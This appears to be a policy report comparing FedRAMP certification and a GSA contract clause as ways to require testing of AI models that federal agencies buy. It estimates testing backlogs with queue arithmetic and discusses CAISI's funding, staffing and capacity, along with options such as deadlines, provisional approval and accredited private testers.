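Another worry is what the tests look for. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said it was unclear what "unsolicited ideological content" means and feared that officials could use the phrase to drop vendors over content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left much less room for political use than the drafts. Both have a point. GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", which come from a 2025 executive order, but a right to test for anything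 and suspend at any time gives officials a lot of discretion. If a vendor can plausibly call a failed test political, other agencies have less reason to trust the result.

### FedRAMP and the clause compared

| | Testing condition in FedRAMP | GSA AI clause |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | At certification, and at model changes if FedRAMP adds a trigger | At any time during the contract |
| Coverage | Cloud services that handle federal data, whichever agency buys them | Language-model products bought through GSA contracts, whether or not they run in the cloud |
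| Expertise | Security reviewers and accredited assessors, with CAISI's help | Whoever the government assigns |
| Remedy | Corrective plan, public notice, revocation for all agencies | Suspension or termination of a contract |
| Durability | The FedRAMP Act expires in December 2027 unless Congress renews it | Until GSA rescinds it or writes it into regulation |

A contract clause allows faster testing, because an agency can test a chatbot the week a new model arrives without asking FedRAMP to reopen its review. But a FedRAMP condition would apply before agencies come to depend on a product, and Microsoft's GCC High showed how much that matters.

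A FedRAMP condition and a contract clause are closer on coverage. GSA planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule in an update scheduled for November 6. FedRAMP's fast lane required AI services to be available through that catalog, so the clause should reach the best-known chatbots. But some companies told GSA they might look for government contracts elsewhere, and the clause would not cover a sale through another agency's own contract. FedRAMP's requirements would still apply to that sale.

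Neither contracting offices nor FedRAMP has enough people who can test a model. Contracting officers are experts in contracts, and FedRAMP's reviewers are experts in security. GSA has an advantage because it is already working with CAISI on evaluations for its USAi platform. It could run a test once and give the results to every office that buys from the Schedule.

FedRAMP has the stronger formal remedy because revoking a product's certification applies across the government. That reach also makes officials hesitate to use it on a product that many agencies need. Under the contract clause, one agency can suspend a chatbot while others keep using it, so a suspension should be easier to order. But it has less effect on a large company, which may lose only one customer.

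The clause is more durable than it looks. GSA can rescind the deviation without Congress, but the clause stays in signed contracts until someone changes them.

The contract clause works better today for accuracy tests and for any test an agency wants to run after it starts using a product. FedRAMP would work better for a security test whose result many agencies need, because the presumption of adequacy would apply to it. GSA runs both, so it could test under the clause and put the security results in the FedRAMP file.

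### Lessons from cybersecurity purchasing

The government has tried to raise standards through contracts before. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws lessons for AI from the Defense Department's cybersecurity rules and from FedRAMP. It argues for purchasing rules because the government awards more than $760 billion in contracts a year and suppliers often apply its requirements to their commercial products too. AI accounted for a small part of that total, $3.3 billion in 2022.

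The study's first lesson is to match requirements to risk. Schoemaker thought OMB's two categories at the time, for AI affecting safety and AI affecting rights, were too coarse because they treated a sorting arm on an assembly line like a missile's seeker. The government has not moved far toward finer categories. OMB's April 2025 guidance singles out "high-impact" uses, FedRAMP's classes mainly reflect the sensitivity of data, and the GSA clause gives the government the same testing rights over a letter-drafting tool as over an agent that edits records. Executive Order 14409 sets a threshold for dangerous models, but that threshold is classified and concerns hacking.

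The second lesson is that suppliers' own claims need checking. The Defense Department at first let contractors attest that they were secure. In a 2022 survey of 300 defense suppliers, 70 percent claimed compliance based on a self-assessment, but only 13 percent met the minimum requirements. An audit costs each company about $37,000 a year, compared with $14,300 for a self-assessment. After suppliers protested, the department cut the number of vendors that would need an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. Schoemaker concluded that the government should save audits for riskier systems.

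This lesson has held up well, but the GSA clause follows it only in part. According to Wiley, contractors show compliance partly through attestations from their subcontractors, which is close to the method that failed in defense. The government's right to test could expose a false claim about a model's behavior, but only if the government exercises that right.

Training was the third problem. The Defense Department made its cybersecurity standard mandatory in 2017 but didn't establish instruction and annual training for its own staff until 2020. GSA left about three weeks between adding the AI clause to its memo and making it mandatory. In an earlier version of the memo, GSA told purchasing staff with questions about the new rules to first upload the text to GSAi, the agency's own AI tool, and ask it. That may help staff find a deadline in a long document, but it won't teach them to judge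 whether a failed test reflects a problem with the chatbot or with the test.

Fourth, Schoemaker recommended using outside auditors while leaving the final decision to the government, and presented FedRAMP as the program that had got this right. The later GCC High case counts against that view, because the government kept the final decision and approved the product even though its reviewers had found the evidence inadequate. Schoemaker also expected AI audits to be manageable because they would examine one product at a time rather than a whole company, but an audit that narrow would probably have missed the weakness behind the Hugging Face break-in.

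Schoemaker's last recommendation was to make suppliers report AI incidents and to share the reports across agencies. The clause does part of this by requiring contractors to report material violations to the contracting officer within 72 hours, in addition to giving the seven-day notice. But it doesn't ensure that other agencies using the same model are told, whereas FedRAMP requires providers to notify all their agency customers of significant changes. Sending the clause's reports to FedRAMP as well would be an easy improvement.

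### What both would miss

Neither a FedRAMP testing condition nor the GSA clause would cover a model that a developer uses only internally. No agency relies on such a model, so FedRAMP has nothing to certify, and the clause doesn't apply to a contractor's internal tools. The model can still do harm outside the company, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. CAISI's agreements and the September accord could cover some of these models, but both are voluntary.

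Both FedRAMP and the contract clause could miss open-weight models that an agency downloads and runs itself. FedRAMP might certify the rented servers, but there would be no provider to file test results for the model. The clause would apply only if the agency bought the system from a contractor through GSA. The White House's reviews leave out open models. The agency would have the weights, so it or CAISI could test the model without the developer's permission, but no rule requires anyone to do so.

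FedRAMP excludes classified systems, and the Defense Department sets its own security requirements for contractors. A defense office that orders a chatbot through GSA's Schedule could come under the clause, but one that uses its own contract would not. Offices that do defense or classified work may have the most reason to test a model's hacking skill, and a condition confined to FedRAMP would cover them least.

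Some agencies also use cloud services that FedRAMP never certified; GAO found nine that did. A testing condition in FedRAMP wouldn't cover those services, and it might increase their use if it delayed a popular model long enough for staff to look for another way to get it. The contract clause would cover an uncertified service bought through a GSA contract, but not an employee's use of a free public chatbot for work, because the agency has no contract for it.

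## What does the backlog history predict for model testing?

A testing condition would probably create a backlog if CAISI had to test every new model before agencies could use it, because developers release models faster than CAISI has been testing them. A backlog would be much less likely if the condition covered only the most capable models. FedRAMP's history also suggests that officials facing a long queue would make the tests less thorough, so a short queue wouldn't prove that the testing was good.

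### How a queue grows

In fiscal 2023, FedRAMP received 67 files, but it averaged fewer than 50 certifications a year. If both rates had continued, the review queue would have grown by at least 17 files a year, or at least 68 over four years.

In mid-2024, FedRAMP had more than 75 services waiting for review. At 50 reviews a year, it would have needed about a year and a half to clear the queue. Final reviews were taking over a year on average, so the estimate is about right.

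When a queue's length is stable, Little's law says that the average number of files under review equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average review time. By late July 2025, FedRAMP had received 69 files in about ten months, or 1.6 a week, and a typical review took under five weeks. At those rates, about eight files would be under review at once, which fits the "under 15" that FedRAMP reported.

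### The same arithmetic for AI models

Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. At that pace, Google would release about 30 models a year. If each review took 30 days, the longest early-access period under Executive Order 14409, Google alone would have two or three models under review at any time.

The table extends this to more developers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, counts roughly five frontier developers. The 90-day rows use the review period the White House first proposed, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. All the figures are illustrative and assume every developer releases 30 models a year, which is probably too high because few companies would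 keep up Google's autumn pace.

| Developers | Releases tested | Models tested a year | Review time | Average number under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 30 | 30 days | 2 or 3 |
| 5 | All | 150 | 7 days | 3 |
| 5 | All | 150 | 30 days | 12 |
| 5 | All | 150 | 90 days | 37 |
| 5 | One in five | 30 | 30 days | 2 or 3 |
| 5 | One in five | 30 | 90 days | 7 |
| 20 | All | 600 | 30 days | 49 |
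| 20 | One in five | 120 | 30 days | 10 |

A tester with 12 teams can have 12 models under review without a backlog. With six teams, each taking 30 days per model, it could finish about 73 models a year. If 150 arrived in the first year, 77 would be waiting at the end of it, and the next to arrive would wait more than a year.

Choosing which models to test affects the backlog as much as working faster does. Testing one in five releases from five developers takes no more work than testing every release from one developer. A tester with enough capacity on average would still have a short queue whenever several developers released models in the same week.

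### How much can CAISI test?

NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, 2026. If nearly all of them came after the first agreements with developers in August 2024, CAISI was completing about two a month, or 24 a year. That is fewer than the number of releases Google would make in a year at its autumn pace, but close to the 30 evaluations a year CAISI would need to test one in five releases from five developers.

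CAISI may be able to test models faster than it has in the past, since before that May it had announced agreements with only two developers and depended on them for access to unreleased models. It also wouldn't have to do all the testing, because the NSA administers the classified hacking benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

CAISI has little money for a larger role. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). IFP, a think tank, puts the total at about $15 million by adding a year's share of a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP also estimated the cost of a "limited" CAISI, able to run basic evaluations, and an "equipped" one, able to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns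 it.

| Annual funding for CAISI | Amount |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
| Fiscal 2026, including the loan | About $15 million |
| House bill H.R. 9363 | $20 million |
| IFP's "limited" CAISI | $26 million |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's "equipped" CAISI | $84 million |
| Estimate by Representative Jay Obernolte, the House bill's sponsor | Close to $100 million |

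IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing or outside experts. CAISI may pay some of its current staff less, so 43 is a rough estimate of its size.

People of different political views say CAISI is underfunded. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, argues that $15 million is too little to assess models systematically and calls for at least $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that CAISI could use more resources. Obernolte, a Republican, proposed an amendment to raise the amount in the bill to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need.

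More money would not quickly produce more testers. Kratsios said the government struggles to recruit people who could earn much more in industry. CAISI has also had trouble keeping leaders. According to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, one director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information.

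IFP expects CAISI's workload to change over time. Building the tests takes most of the early effort, and a finished test can last for years, so staff could later move from writing tests to running them. Running them still takes skill, because evaluators have to try different tools and instructions to bring out a model's full ability, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check that a success or failure was real.

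### Keeping a queue from blocking purchases

**A deadline** would let the provider go ahead if the tester didn't finish in time. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan points out that such a requirement is limited by CAISI's capacity and would be weakest when CAISI was busiest.

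The arithmetic supports Khan. If 150 models arrived in a year and CAISI could finish testing 24, about 126 would go ahead without a completed test. No provider would wait longer than the deadline, so the official figures would show no backlog.

Khan suggests either giving CAISI enough money to keep up or extending the deadline for a limited time when CAISI misses it. An extension would help after a burst of releases but would do little about a permanent shortage of testing capacity, because CAISI would still finish testing only 24 models a year and the others would wait longer before going ahead untested.

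**Provisional approval** would let agencies use a model while testing continued. OMB similarly allows temporary authorizations of up to twelve months for cloud services. Agencies could come to depend on the model before the results arrive, as they did with Microsoft's GCC High during its long review. Officials could reduce that risk by limiting who uses the model and for what. For example, a benefits office might let 50 employees draft letters with it, but not let it edit claimants' records until the test was complete.

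The government has already used staged access for some commercial models. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration approved. On the same day, the government let Anthropic restore its Mythos 5 model to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, two weeks after forcing it offline (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a temporary step but said it shouldn't become the long-term default.

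**Testing by model family** would reduce the number of tests. CAISI could test the most powerful model in a family such as Gemini 4 and apply the result to the others. If it tested one in four releases from five developers, it would test about 38 models a year instead of 150. But a smaller model may have weaker safeguards than the one CAISI tested, and a later model in the family may be more capable. OpenAI's proposal calls for clear thresholds for retesting later versions. Without them, a developer could avoid a new test by keeping an old family name.

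**Accredited private testers** would add capacity, but FedRAMP's experience shows that a backlog can still form at the government's review. Accredited firms had already assessed the 75 services in the backlog, but FedRAMP's own staff still had to review every file. To avoid this, the government would have to accept most private results without repeating the review, perhaps checking a sample.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, expects the government to need private help with testing eventually. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* argues that government examiners could keep the necessary expertise but probably couldn't keep up with the number of examinations. It proposes three phases. The government would do all the examinations at first. Next, each developer would need one government and one private examination for each type of risk. In the last phase,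 two private testers would examine each developer, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. The government's workload would therefore not fall much until the last phase, and ARI isn't sure that enough qualified private testers will emerge.

Khan is less convinced that private testers are needed. FedRAMP uses outside assessors because it has more services than the government could assess itself. With only about five AI developers, government staff could assess them directly, perhaps faster and more independently. The disagreement depends partly on whether testers examine companies or models, since a government team could manage five yearly company audits but might not manage 150 model tests. Khan accepts that the number of model versions could grow enough to justify a mix of government and private testers.

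Testers paid by AI companies would have the same conflict of interest as FedRAMP's assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund the testers.

Testing after deployment would eliminate the wait, but agencies would find some problems too late. GSA's contract clause already allows it. If a chatbot writes clumsy letters, an agency can stop using it and correct the letters. But if it reveals claimants' medical details in its first week, a test in the fourth week can't undo the disclosure.

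An agency can also shorten a queue by doing less in each review, as FedRAMP did. Under similar pressure, CAISI might replace weeks of expert work with a standard set of questions. That approach can cover many models. Scale AI ran roughly 30 frontier models on its 600-question chemistry test, according to FedScoop. But a question set can't show everything a determined person could do with a model, so anyone who publishes a count of completed tests should also describe what each test involved.

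### How far does the comparison with cloud services hold?

The small number of frontier developers makes a long delay less likely. Hundreds of companies have sought FedRAMP certification, many of them new to the process, and GAO found that poorly prepared providers slowed the reviews. Five developers that submit models regularly would learn what the tester needs. Each cloud service needs its own FedRAMP file, but one test could cover every cloud service that offers the same model.

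A model test also needs less paperwork. Missing diagrams held up FedRAMP's review of GCC High for years, whereas a model tester mainly needs access to the model, enough computing power and people who know how to test it. An audit of the developer's security would be closer to a FedRAMP review and could stall for the same reasons.

The speed of AI releases makes delay both more likely and more damaging. A FedRAMP certification that arrived a year late was still useful because the provider was usually still selling the same service, but an AI model may be out of date by then. Some developers would withdraw older models from the queue when newer ones replaced them, which would shorten the queue even though no one had tested the withdrawn models. Agencies would have skipped them or, if the rules allowed provisional use, used them untested.

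Secret tests would probably add to the delay. They require staff with security clearances and access to classified computers, and Khan says the arrangements for sharing classified information with CAISI's evaluators don't yet exist in usable form. Developers also can't fully prepare for a test they haven't seen, and in August the White House had not disclosed its testing metrics (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). But there is a good reason for some secrecy. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models can learn widely available tests, which makes their scores less meaningful.

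Delays also depend on whether tests run in turn or at the same time. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share models with British testers until it had taken steps to secure US systems (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). If two governments each take 30 days and test one after the other, the developer waits 60 days instead of 30, and twice as many models are under review at any time. OpenAI's proposal would let outside evaluators work before or alongside CAISI.

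The lack of an agreed passing score could cause delay if officials had the power to refuse a model, because each difficult result could start an argument about the standard, as happened with GCC High. If CAISI only had to file the result, it could finish a test without deciding whether the model was safe enough. The methods aren't settled either, as the request for comments in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) shows.

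The government's treatment of Anthropic's Fable 5 model shows what can happen without a clear standard. Sexton says the government effectively suspended the model worldwide in June after another company found a way around its safeguards, then lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made it safe. In August, senators asked what process and standards the administration used to restrict models (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). A written condition with a public standard might cause less delay than restrictions like these, even if it added a formal step.

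A delay would also affect more agencies. Sponsoring agencies could use the services in FedRAMP's old backlog while they waited, but a rule requiring a test before any agency switched to a new model would keep all agencies on the previous model until the test was done.

### Would delay favor large companies?

A delay would probably hurt a company with one product more than one with many. While Google waited for a test of its newest model, it could keep selling agencies the previous one, but a startup waiting for a test of its first model would have nothing to sell them. If developers had to pay for the tests, the cost would also burden the startup more, as FedRAMP's assessment costs already do.

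A first-come, first-served queue could make this worse. If Google submitted 30 models a year and a startup submitted one, the startup's model might have to wait behind several of Google's. CAISI could prevent this by limiting how many models each developer could have under review at once.

Large companies also know more about the current review process. Semafor reported that the administration generally left smaller and open-source AI companies out of its talks about the framework. In September, more than 25 groups used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to publish it. The coalition argues that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers while others work without knowing the rules, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). For now, the reviews are voluntary, and a company left out of them also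 avoids the wait. The coalition's argument would be stronger if the reviews became a condition of selling to agencies.

A threshold could protect small developers by exempting them. ARI would cover only companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Most of the delay would then fall on large companies. ARI concedes that computing power is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, so a small company might build a dangerous model without reaching the threshold. Khan argues that the requirement could work like a "tollbooth," because a growing startup would face the cost of testing just as it began to compete with the largest developers.

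Many smaller companies build software on another developer's model and sell it to agencies. They would gain from a testing condition if they could reuse that developer's results for free. If every product needed its own test, they would have to pay for one each time they changed models, and they might wait longest if the developer gave its own products priority.
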